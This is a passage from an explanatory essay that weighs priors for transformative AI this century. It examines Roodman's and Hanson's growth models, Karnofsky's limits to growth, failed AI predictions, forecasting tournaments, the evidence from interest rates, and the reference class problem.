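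The curve also implies faster growth than the economy has had. With *B* at 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but it had grown by an average of 3.7% a year since 2000. On the curve, output doubles within about nine years of 2019. At 3% a year, it would grow by about 30% in that time.

Roodman tested the model similarly, by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and output at each date since 1990 was low relative to them. The model therefore underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

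Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation has been pushed beyond the conditions in which it works, and suggests that delays in adopting inventions or a shortage of energy would slow growth first. When he adds natural resources that production uses up to the model, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that if the long-run pattern continues, growth will surge again. His evidence supports this much weaker claim better than it supports a forecast for 2047.

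### Ancient data and falling birth rates

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Roodman's population figures come mostly from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they occasionally guessed. One widely used database puts the margin of error for population at 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1 and 25% in 1700. Published estimates agree fairly well, but largely because historians have copied and adjusted earlier ones. For income, Roodman assumes $400 a person in 10,000 BCE and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population.

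These problems don't undermine the broad conclusion that growth accelerated, because output grew more than ten-thousandfold. But the data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps, which matters more for a forecast. A smooth acceleration suggests that more is coming, while a jump at the industrial revolution need not be followed by another.

Kremer found better evidence for the feedback loop by comparing five regions that had little contact with one another for thousands of years. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match would happen by luck 1 time in 120. But the regions differed in other ways, and Davidson mentions that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals for farming than Australia.

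Whatever drove the acceleration before 1900, part of the loop has since broken. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output led to richer and better-educated people instead of more people. In the equation for technology, *L* therefore no longer rises with *A*. If φ is −1 and population is constant, the growth rate of technology falls to a quarter each time technology doubles. This explains why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century and why Roodman's model forecasts too much growth.

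Income per person still grew by about 2% a year, probably because the number of researchers kept rising. Davidson is about 75% confident that population growth ultimately explains this steady trend. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. The population theory, which also best explains the long acceleration, therefore predicts that incomes will grow more slowly too, unless machines can do the work that additional people would have done.

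Roodman's curve assumes that the old feedback loop still works, but the loop stopped working more than a century ago. This is a serious problem for using the curve's date of 2047 as a prior. Whether something could restart the loop is a question about technology that can't be settled from the curve.

### Growth in separate phases

The alternative to smooth acceleration is a series of phases, each with its own steady growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fits three of them to two million years of estimated output:

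| Phase | Time for output to double | Start of dominance | Doublings of output during the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

In each phase, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If the next transition brought a similar increase, output would double every one to three weeks.

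To estimate when that might happen, Hanson supposes that the industrial phase will last about as many doublings as an earlier one. The date depends on which earlier phase he uses, whether he fits three phases or four, and how he counts the doublings. He also tries adding the growth of animal brains before humans as an extra phase. He gets ten dates in all, of which three (1963, 1976 and 1996) have passed, five fall between 2032 and 2075, and two fall after 2100.

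The ten forecasts reuse the same few transitions under different assumptions, so they are not independent. Hanson also found that with data only up to 1900, his preferred model put the start of industrial dominance in 2060 instead of 2020, so its dates can easily be wrong by decades. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year. The economy should by now be well on the way to that rate, but growth is still near 3%.

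The hunting phase has an even weaker basis. Hanson takes one of its two population figures, about half a million people some 750,000 years ago, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. When Roodman repeated Weiss's calculation, he got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily accepted that his paper probably contained an error. In this version of his own paper, Hanson called a dramatic change within the next century likely. In a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one, which seems about right.

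Ege Erdil turned Hanson's phases into a probability in an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. He assumes that a phase has the same unknown chance of ending at any point, measured in doublings of output. The two completed phases lasted about 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and he puts the industrial phase at about 10 so far, a total of 26.4. With his starting assumptions, the chance that the industrial phase lasts at least *x* more doublings works out as

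$$\left(\frac{26.4}{26.4+x}\right)^2$$

The exponent is 2 because two phases have ended. The formula gives a 14% chance of a transition within two more doublings, which is Erdil's figure.

Erdil takes the current doubling time of output to be about 20 years. At that rate, output doubles 3.7 times between the end of 2026 and 2100, and the chance of a transition is 23%. If growth slows to 2% a year, output doubles only about twice, and the chance falls to 14%. Slower growth delays the transition because he measures phases in output instead of years.

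This is close to Davidson's estimate for AGI, which comes from different reasoning, but the agreement depends on the distribution Erdil chose. He also tried one that allows for much longer phases, which gives only an 8% chance by 2100. He prefers the first because thousands of further doublings may be physically impossible. That is a good reason to distrust the second distribution for the very distant future, but it doesn't show which is better for the next 74 years. With two completed phases as evidence, the choice of distribution affects the estimate about as much as the data do.

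Erdil's 23% also covers transitions of any kind. If one comes in the next hundred years or so, he gives AI a 65% chance of being the cause, which would put the chance of a transition caused by AI at 15%. But he reaches the 65% partly by looking at which fields are growing fast today, so that step already uses evidence about AI.

### Growth that cannot continue

Karnofsky makes a different argument from the same history, which doesn't depend on what caused growth to accelerate. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the economy keeps growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would then be larger by a factor of

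$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that such an economy is imaginable but argues that it would require a far more radical transformation of society than any so far. Either way, growth of a few percent a year in a world much like ours has to stop within about 80 centuries. It could end in stagnation, in an explosion that quickly reaches the physical limits, or in a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

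The arithmetic is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who assumes 2% growth is permanent, but it is much weaker evidence about this century. If present growth must end within 82 centuries, and we have no idea when, the chance that it ends in any particular century is about 1.2%, and only part of that is the chance of a growth explosion.

Energy gives tighter limits. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, an article in Scientific American, adds that at that rate waste heat would boil water at the Earth's surface in little more than 400 years. If growth is equally likely to end at any point in those 400 years, the chance that it ends in a given century rises to about 25%. But this limit is a reason to expect slower growth rather than faster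 growth. If energy use rose by 30% a year, the Earth would reach the same temperature in about 35 years.

The argument better supports Karnofsky's other claim, that this could be the most important century. If growth like ours can't last for more than 82 further centuries, ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Someone who expects the most important century to be one of those could start with a prior of about 1 in 80 instead of 1 in 1,000. The argument removes an objection to expecting transformative AI this century but hardly raises the probability. Karnofsky takes an explosion seriously because of Roodman's curve and the possibility that AI could do the work of human minds.

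### Does economics rule out explosive growth?

Davidson wrote his report on growth to check a colleague's estimate that transformative AI had about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. If economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth until then, the estimate had to be wrong. He concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century, and that explosive growth in that time is "plausible but far from certain". He also considers stagnation plausible.

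Part of his case is that steady growth is hard to explain. In most models meant to explain technological progress rather than assume it, growth stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Growth accelerates without limit if the value is slightly higher and fades away if it is slightly lower. Roodman reached a similar result when he let output affect every input to production, including technology and population. This weakens the sceptic's case, because a trend without a good explanation could end for reasons we don't understand. Still, 150 years of steady growth are some evidence that it will continue, even if economists can't explain it, and growth in this period is better measured than in any earlier one.

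Davidson starts by noting, before he considers theory, that growth has increased a great deal in the past and may do so again. This also answers the objection that 30% growth is far outside the observed range, since 3% growth was just as far outside the range observed by 1400.

A stronger objection is that some work may be impossible to automate. Suppose that a tenth of all work will always need people and that machines do the rest at almost no cost. Once everyone has moved into the remaining tenth, output will be ten times as high, and it will then stop rising until people get better at that work. At 30% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about nine years, so a bottleneck of this size would cut an explosion short without preventing it. But if automation took 50 years to spread, the same increase would mean growth of less than 5% a year, and there would be no explosion. In a talk at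 the Hoover Institution, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones asked whether bottlenecks sharply limit the prospects for faster growth over the next two decades.

Even the modern trend may not be exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If an index of it gains one point a year, it grows by 1% when it stands at 100 but by only 0.5% when it reaches 200.

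If they are right, the growth rate should fall unless the yearly gain increases. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* by Philippon (2023), finds that the gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Three increases in less than four centuries make another before 2100 plausible. But none brought growth anywhere near 30% a year, so they are a better precedent for a new general-purpose technology than for explosive growth.

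### AI's effect on output so far

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned data centres would require investment averaging 3.6% of American output a year from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share than the country's railway, electrification or telecommunications booms took up.

The AI boom has had a small effect on output. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The figure is this low because companies import about three quarters of the extra equipment and construction. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. An economy growing by 30% a year would grow that much in just over a week.

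Both of Furman's figures measure extra spending, which any investment boom would produce. An explosion would require AI to raise how much the economy can produce, and he calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which was largely completed in June. They find that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and they think the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes.

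These findings are evidence against an economic transformation already being under way, but much weaker evidence against one later this century. Erdil points out that earlier transitions became visible less than half an economic doubling time in advance, which today would mean less than ten years. Hanson's projection implies even less warning. In his example, a new phase first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% (for example, from 3% to about 3.2%). The effect in 2040 is less than a tenth of that, yet by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

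If Hanson is right about how transitions begin, the next one would start in a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Companies that build AI models fit this description. Carollo and colleagues report that these companies have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But Hanson warns that fast-growing activities are common, and that almost all of them slow down once the size of the whole economy begins to limit them.

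## Should failed predictions, forecasters or markets lower the starting point?

Many people doubt transformative AI for reasons that require no knowledge of how AI works. Most confident predictions about thinking machines have failed so far, people with good forecasting records are cautious, and investors lend money for 30 years as if nothing dramatic were coming. But forecasters and investors have looked at AI themselves, so their views already draw on AI-specific evidence. Anyone who lowers a prior because of those views cannot count that evidence again later.

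### The record of AI predictions

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of AI and traced famous predictions to their original sources. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that creating artificial intelligence would be a substantially solved problem within a generation.

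Some of the best-known predictions make the hype look worse than it was. Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it.

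After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. The complaint that people have always said human-level AI was close therefore fits the field's first 17 years much better than the next 20.

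This history is hard to turn into a failure rate. The search produced 65 dated forecasts, but 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is less selective. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nearly six in ten were therefore wrong, and the rest could still be right.

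Even a perfect collection of past predictions would not help much in judging whether AGI will arrive this century. Because AGI has not arrived, every forecast that it would be here by now has failed. This would be true whether AGI comes in 2040 or never, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1. The day before the Wright brothers first flew, every expired prediction of powered flight had failed too. Someone who has already counted the years without AGI as evidence, as Davidson does, learns almost nothing more about when it will arrive from learning that other people expected it sooner.

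In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A critic in 1968 had good reason to trust Simon's dates less, but not to think that computers would still be losing at the end of the century.

The failed predictions mean that experts' confidence deserves less weight. This affects Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds, which relies partly on a survey of AI researchers, much more than it affects Davidson's prior, because his first-trial probability of 1/300 wasn't based on the pioneers' optimism.

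There is little evidence on the accuracy of more careful forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions about AI, 69 of them resolved, with horizons from six months to more than six years. For comparison, Prieto also looked at 34 resolved questions answered by a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no evidence of bias in either direction. There is even less evidence for longer-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that old forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to score. Karnofsky looked widely for systematic evidence about prominent futurists and reported on his blog, Cold Takes, that the main finding was how hard their record is to judge.

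### People who call their cause momentous

A broader version of this doubt extends beyond AI. Throughout history, people have claimed that their own work was hugely important, and most of them must have been wrong. Karnofsky accepts this but replies that we should ask whether the case for transformative AI has better arguments, or more trustworthy people, behind it than the other claims had. He also makes the complaint described earlier, that a rule for dismissing all such claims would mislead anyone who really did live at a momentous time. That complaint counts only against people who refuse to look at further evidence.

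A better reply is that the false claims give us no reason to go below the prior we already had. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but the house is no less likely to be on fire than it was before the alarm sounded. If people call their cause momentous about as often when it isn't as when it is, their saying so has a likelihood ratio near 1. We should then rely on whatever else we know, such as how long ambitious research usually takes. Only people who had raised their estimate because AI researchers seemed excited need to lower it again.

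A sceptic could answer that momentous claims form a reference class, and that only a tiny share of them came true. The sceptic would then need a list of such claims and a way of deciding which were right. The list would include both predictions of the Second Coming and warnings about nuclear weapons, and the share that came true would depend mostly on who compiled it.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes several people he now thinks he dismissed too quickly. They bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important, and included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought it was a bad bet at the time, but writes that it paid off more than he could have imagined. His account is a useful warning against dismissing people without hearing their arguments. It does not show how often such bets succeed, because he chose the group after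 seeing what happened to it, and he knows they were right about AI only because he has watched AI improve.

Muehlhauser's history includes a better example for sceptics to follow. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of AI research. Muehlhauser expected it to be weak, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus had examined those methods instead of relying on a general rule about enthusiasts.

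### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters, who had good records on short-range questions about politics and economics, and 89 experts on AI and other global risks. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the participants spent four months making forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. Nobody could wait until 2100 to score the long-range answers, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" to reward accuracy on them.

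Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers then sent participants another survey, without rewards or teamwork. The table gives the median answers.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
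| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect, by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 (later survey) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| The same, by 2100 (later survey) | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Only five AI experts answered the questions about Bostrom, so their answers in those rows are weak evidence. The other answers are hard to reconcile. A straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 implies about a 42% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070, more than three times the 13% they gave for AI that can replace human labour. Bostrom might accept something less capable as AGI, which could explain that gap, but wording cannot explain the last two rows. Every group gave 15% growth a higher chance of happening by 2070 than by 2100, which cannot be right because anything that happens by 2070 has also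 happened by 2100.

Sceptics and enthusiasts could therefore both cite the superforecasters, who considered AGI likely this century if Bostrom was the judge, but very fast growth extremely unlikely. Their 3% for very fast growth is a challenge to anyone who expects AI to transform the economy, but it is not a prior for transformative AI, because they had already considered evidence about AI. In their written arguments, the teams mentioned the rapid progress of language models, the possibility that larger models will keep improving, a possible shortage of training data, and the poor record of past AI predictions. Someone who lowers their estimate because of that record, and then lowers it again because the superforecasters are doubtful, is partly counting the same failures twice.

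### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the clearest surprises concern AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard that month. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, which test knowledge, mathematics and reading comprehension. Across these four results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

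On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent. But all four probably came out high because language models improved faster than people expected, so the real ratio is much smaller. The ratio also applies only to forecasts of AI progress over three years. Neither group was more accurate overall on the questions resolved so far, and both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

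The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range views to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. So far, then, the superforecasters' records give us little reason to prefer their judgement about this century.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%, so the concerned group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics'. The two groups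 exchanged evidence and arguments, but neither moved far towards the other.

If both sides had judged the strength of the evidence in the same way, the whole factor of 200 would come from their priors. Different priors are probably part of the explanation, since two months of shared reading removed so little of the gap. But people with the same prior can also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is, so a lasting disagreement does not show which of these happened.

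Some of the disagreement seems to have been about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The question also combined the arrival of powerful AI with its consequences. Someone sure that AGI will arrive in 2050 and that people will control it should give a very low answer, so the sceptics' 0.12% is not evidence that they thought transformative AI unlikely.

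### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

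If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. A median date means a 50% chance by then, so multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by those dates. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 at about half that. The comparison is loose because the two questions differ, but the panel also answered one question twice, in the summer of 2025 and nine months later. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average expectation rose from 7.9 to 8.1 among experts and from 7.5 to 7.9 among superforecasters. In the second round, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching 9 or 10, the part of the scale closest to transformative AI, and superforecasters gave it about 32%.

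The 80% is a forecast of a vote, not quite a probability of AGI. The panel could accept a system that falls short of the definition, or keep arguing about one that meets it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that an earlier report by the institute confused a similar pair of questions. The survey had asked what share of the panel would later choose a scenario of rapid progress, but the report presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress. A person who is 60% sure of an outcome could expect nearly the whole panel to agree on it if it happens.

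None of this supports lowering the starting point. The superforecasters, the more sceptical group in 2022, now put the chance of AGI this century at about four times Davidson's 20%. But they raised their estimate after watching AI improve, so it can't justify a high prior before looking at AI either. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five kinds of experts, finds that every group has moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

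### What interest rates imply

Investors have more to lose from a bad forecast than panel members do. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer in 2050 have less reason to save for it and more reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

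A standard equation from economics shows the size of the effect:

$$r = \rho + p + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *p* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, σ² is the uncertainty about that growth, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year adds 56 percentage points to the interest rate. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were far below that. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating it.

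The equation describes people who are sure of what is coming, and a smaller probability has a much smaller effect. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, and let *q* be the chance that transformative AI arrives before then and makes the payment worthless to its owner, through either extinction or unlimited wealth. If nothing else changes, the bond loses a fraction *q* of its price, and its yearly yield rises by

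$$\frac{-\ln(1-q)}{30}$$

A *q* of 50% adds 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. But Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2060 is 13%, and a *q* of 13% adds less than half a point. That is close to the maximum effect, because AI would probably leave the payment with some value. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against confident forecasts of transformative AI in the next few decades, but hardly any evidence against a prior like Davidson's. A bond that pays out in 2056 also provides almost no evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive between then and 2100.

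Other economists doubt that rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only means more of what people already buy, richer people will value an extra dollar less. But if AI leads to treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which households differ. In its main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

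Some evidence supports the original argument. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), a later version of the paper by Chow and colleagues, compares countries and finds higher real rates where people expect faster growth. But those differences in growth are far smaller than the one transformative AI would cause, and the same people may not gain or lose in both cases.

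A more direct test is to see how markets react when AI companies release new models. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. If investors reason as Chow and colleagues suppose, good news about AI should have pushed yields up.

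Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and some economists attribute the rise to the productivity they expect from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four such estimates over the three days around each major AI release. All four fell, by between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. They warn that these short windows would miss the effect if investors learn about AI more gradually, as they may from company earnings calls.

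The falling yields could mean that investors expect AI to slow growth or make extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations compatible with faster growth. The gains might go to wealthy people who save most of their income, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot tell which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

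If these results hold up, they weaken the inference from low rates. Chow and colleagues' argument requires that good news about AI raise yields. Otherwise, a low yield could mean investors expect AI to change either little or a great deal. Other prices suggest different beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from technology companies' spending on AI that investors expect high growth but are very uncertain about it.

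## Is the choice of comparison arbitrary, and should the answer be one number?

The general reasons for expecting or doubting transformative AI all rest on comparisons, and different comparisons give very different probabilities.

| Comparison | Event | Chance this century |
|---|---|---|
| One century among tens of millions | The most important century | Under 1 in 10 million |
| One launch of a galactic civilisation in 1,000 centuries | The most important century | 0.1% |
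| Two great transitions in 10,000 years, with every century alike | A transition of any kind | 2% |
| Phases of economic growth, measured in doublings of output | A transition of any kind | 8–23% |
| Years of AI research, with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 to 1/100 | AGI | 7–33% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AGI | 26% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | AGI | 55% |
| Roodman's growth curve | Explosive growth | Above 90% |

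The rows' estimates differ partly because they forecast different events. But comparisons can disagree even when the event and the data are the same. Davidson uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions to set a limit on the probability of AGI by 2100. That limit is 29% if each year is weighted by its technological progress, but it would be 1.6% if all years counted equally.

### The reference class problem

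Suppose a couple open a restaurant and wonder whether it will last a year. Most new restaurants in their city do. The last four at their address did not, but both of the couple's earlier restaurants are still open. The new restaurant belongs to all three classes, and each suggests a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Many of them considered it a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that it also affects theories on which probability is a degree of belief, a logical relation or a physical tendency, at least if those theories are specific enough to guide reasoning. He thinks part of the problem disappears once we accept that probabilities are always relative to something. The restaurant has one chance of surviving given its city and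 another given its address, and neither is simply "its chance". But the couple still need to know which figure to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This works fairly well for an insurer, which can look at drivers of the same age in the same city. The narrowest class for AGI contains only AGI, which nobody has built. Any wider class includes things that differ from AGI, such as antibiotics, theorems and farming, and there are too few cases to tell which differences matter.

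Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer can check two ways of grouping drivers against thousands of claims, but a forecaster with two ways of classifying AGI has nothing to check them against until AGI arrives.

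### Why neutrality does not help

Trying to be neutral doesn't avoid the choice of comparison. Under the principle of indifference, you give possibilities equal probability if you have no more reason to expect one than another, but the result depends on how you describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and you know nothing else about them. If you apply the principle to edge length, a cube has an even chance of having an edge shorter than 1 centimetre. But those same cubes have a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so applying the principle to volume makes the chance 1 in 8.

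The same thing happens with AGI. Suppose we knew that it would arrive within the next 222 years, three times the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. Suppose also that AI research so far amounts to 1 unit, and that the total will reach 100 units by the end of 2100, then grow at a slower percentage rate to 1,000 units by the end of the 222 years.

| Neutral about | Calculation | AGI by 2100 |
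|---|---|---|
| The year AGI arrives | 74/222 | 33% |
| The total research it needs | 99/999 | 10% |
| The logarithm of the total research it needs | log 100 / log 1,000 | 67% |

In the last row, each tenfold increase in research has the same chance of producing AGI, and two of the three increases happen by 2100. Davidson's percentage trials are based on similar reasoning. This may be sensible, but it is a belief about how research works, so it needs an argument.

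Laplace's rule has the same weakness, although it was meant to express complete ignorance. If each calendar year since 1956 counts as one trial, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson finds that starting the count in 1800 lowers this to 7% and starting in 2000 raises it to 43%. Counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial instead gives 71%. This figure is high because the rule's probability is roughly the share of all trials up to 2036 that are still to come, and in a fast-growing field most of the work happens late.

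Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability by asking how likely success should be within a fixed period, such as the first 20 years of effort. It then makes no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But someone has to choose the probability for those 20 years, and it can't be derived from ignorance.

### Weighting several classes

Davidson draws a rough limit or estimate from each of his four reference classes and weights it by relevance, rather than looking for a single correct class. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he says the weight depends on whether AGI is a typical member of the class, how convincing the argument from the class to the number is, and whether the members of the class are about equally hard to achieve.

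Averaging several reference classes makes the result less dependent on one badly chosen class, but someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose three classes give probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give an average of 17%, and the same weights in reverse order give 31%. These averages are much closer together than the original figures, but that isn't evidence that they are more accurate, because averaging would narrow the range even if all three classes were irrelevant.

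People can also agree on the weights but disagree about how to average. The simple average of 1 in 1,000 and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the two odds multiplied together) gives about 1.6%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay about the risk of catastrophe from AI, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the discussion of the essay, Bates defends the geometric mean of odds as a default for that problem but accepts there is a reasonable argument for simple averages too.

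For a prior, the simple average is the better choice. If two figures come from rival hypotheses that we think are equally likely to be right, the rules of probability require us to average them this way. A sceptic who finds 10% too high should argue that the hypothesis behind the 20% deserves less than half the weight.

### Naming the argument

In a 2021 post called *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the actual argument instead. He complains that people use the phrase for reference classes, extrapolated trends, deference to experts and suspicion of anything that sounds weird. There is evidence that reference classes improve some forecasts, but he thinks the shared label has given the other methods undeserved credibility.

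If we do this, several rows of the table become less convincing. The first two concern the most important century, which is a different event from the arrival of transformative AI. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 we should have given AGI an even chance of arriving within a year. Roodman's curve depends on a link between output and population that broke more than a century ago. The flat rate of 2% doesn't account for how unusual it is for people to be trying to build a thinking machine.

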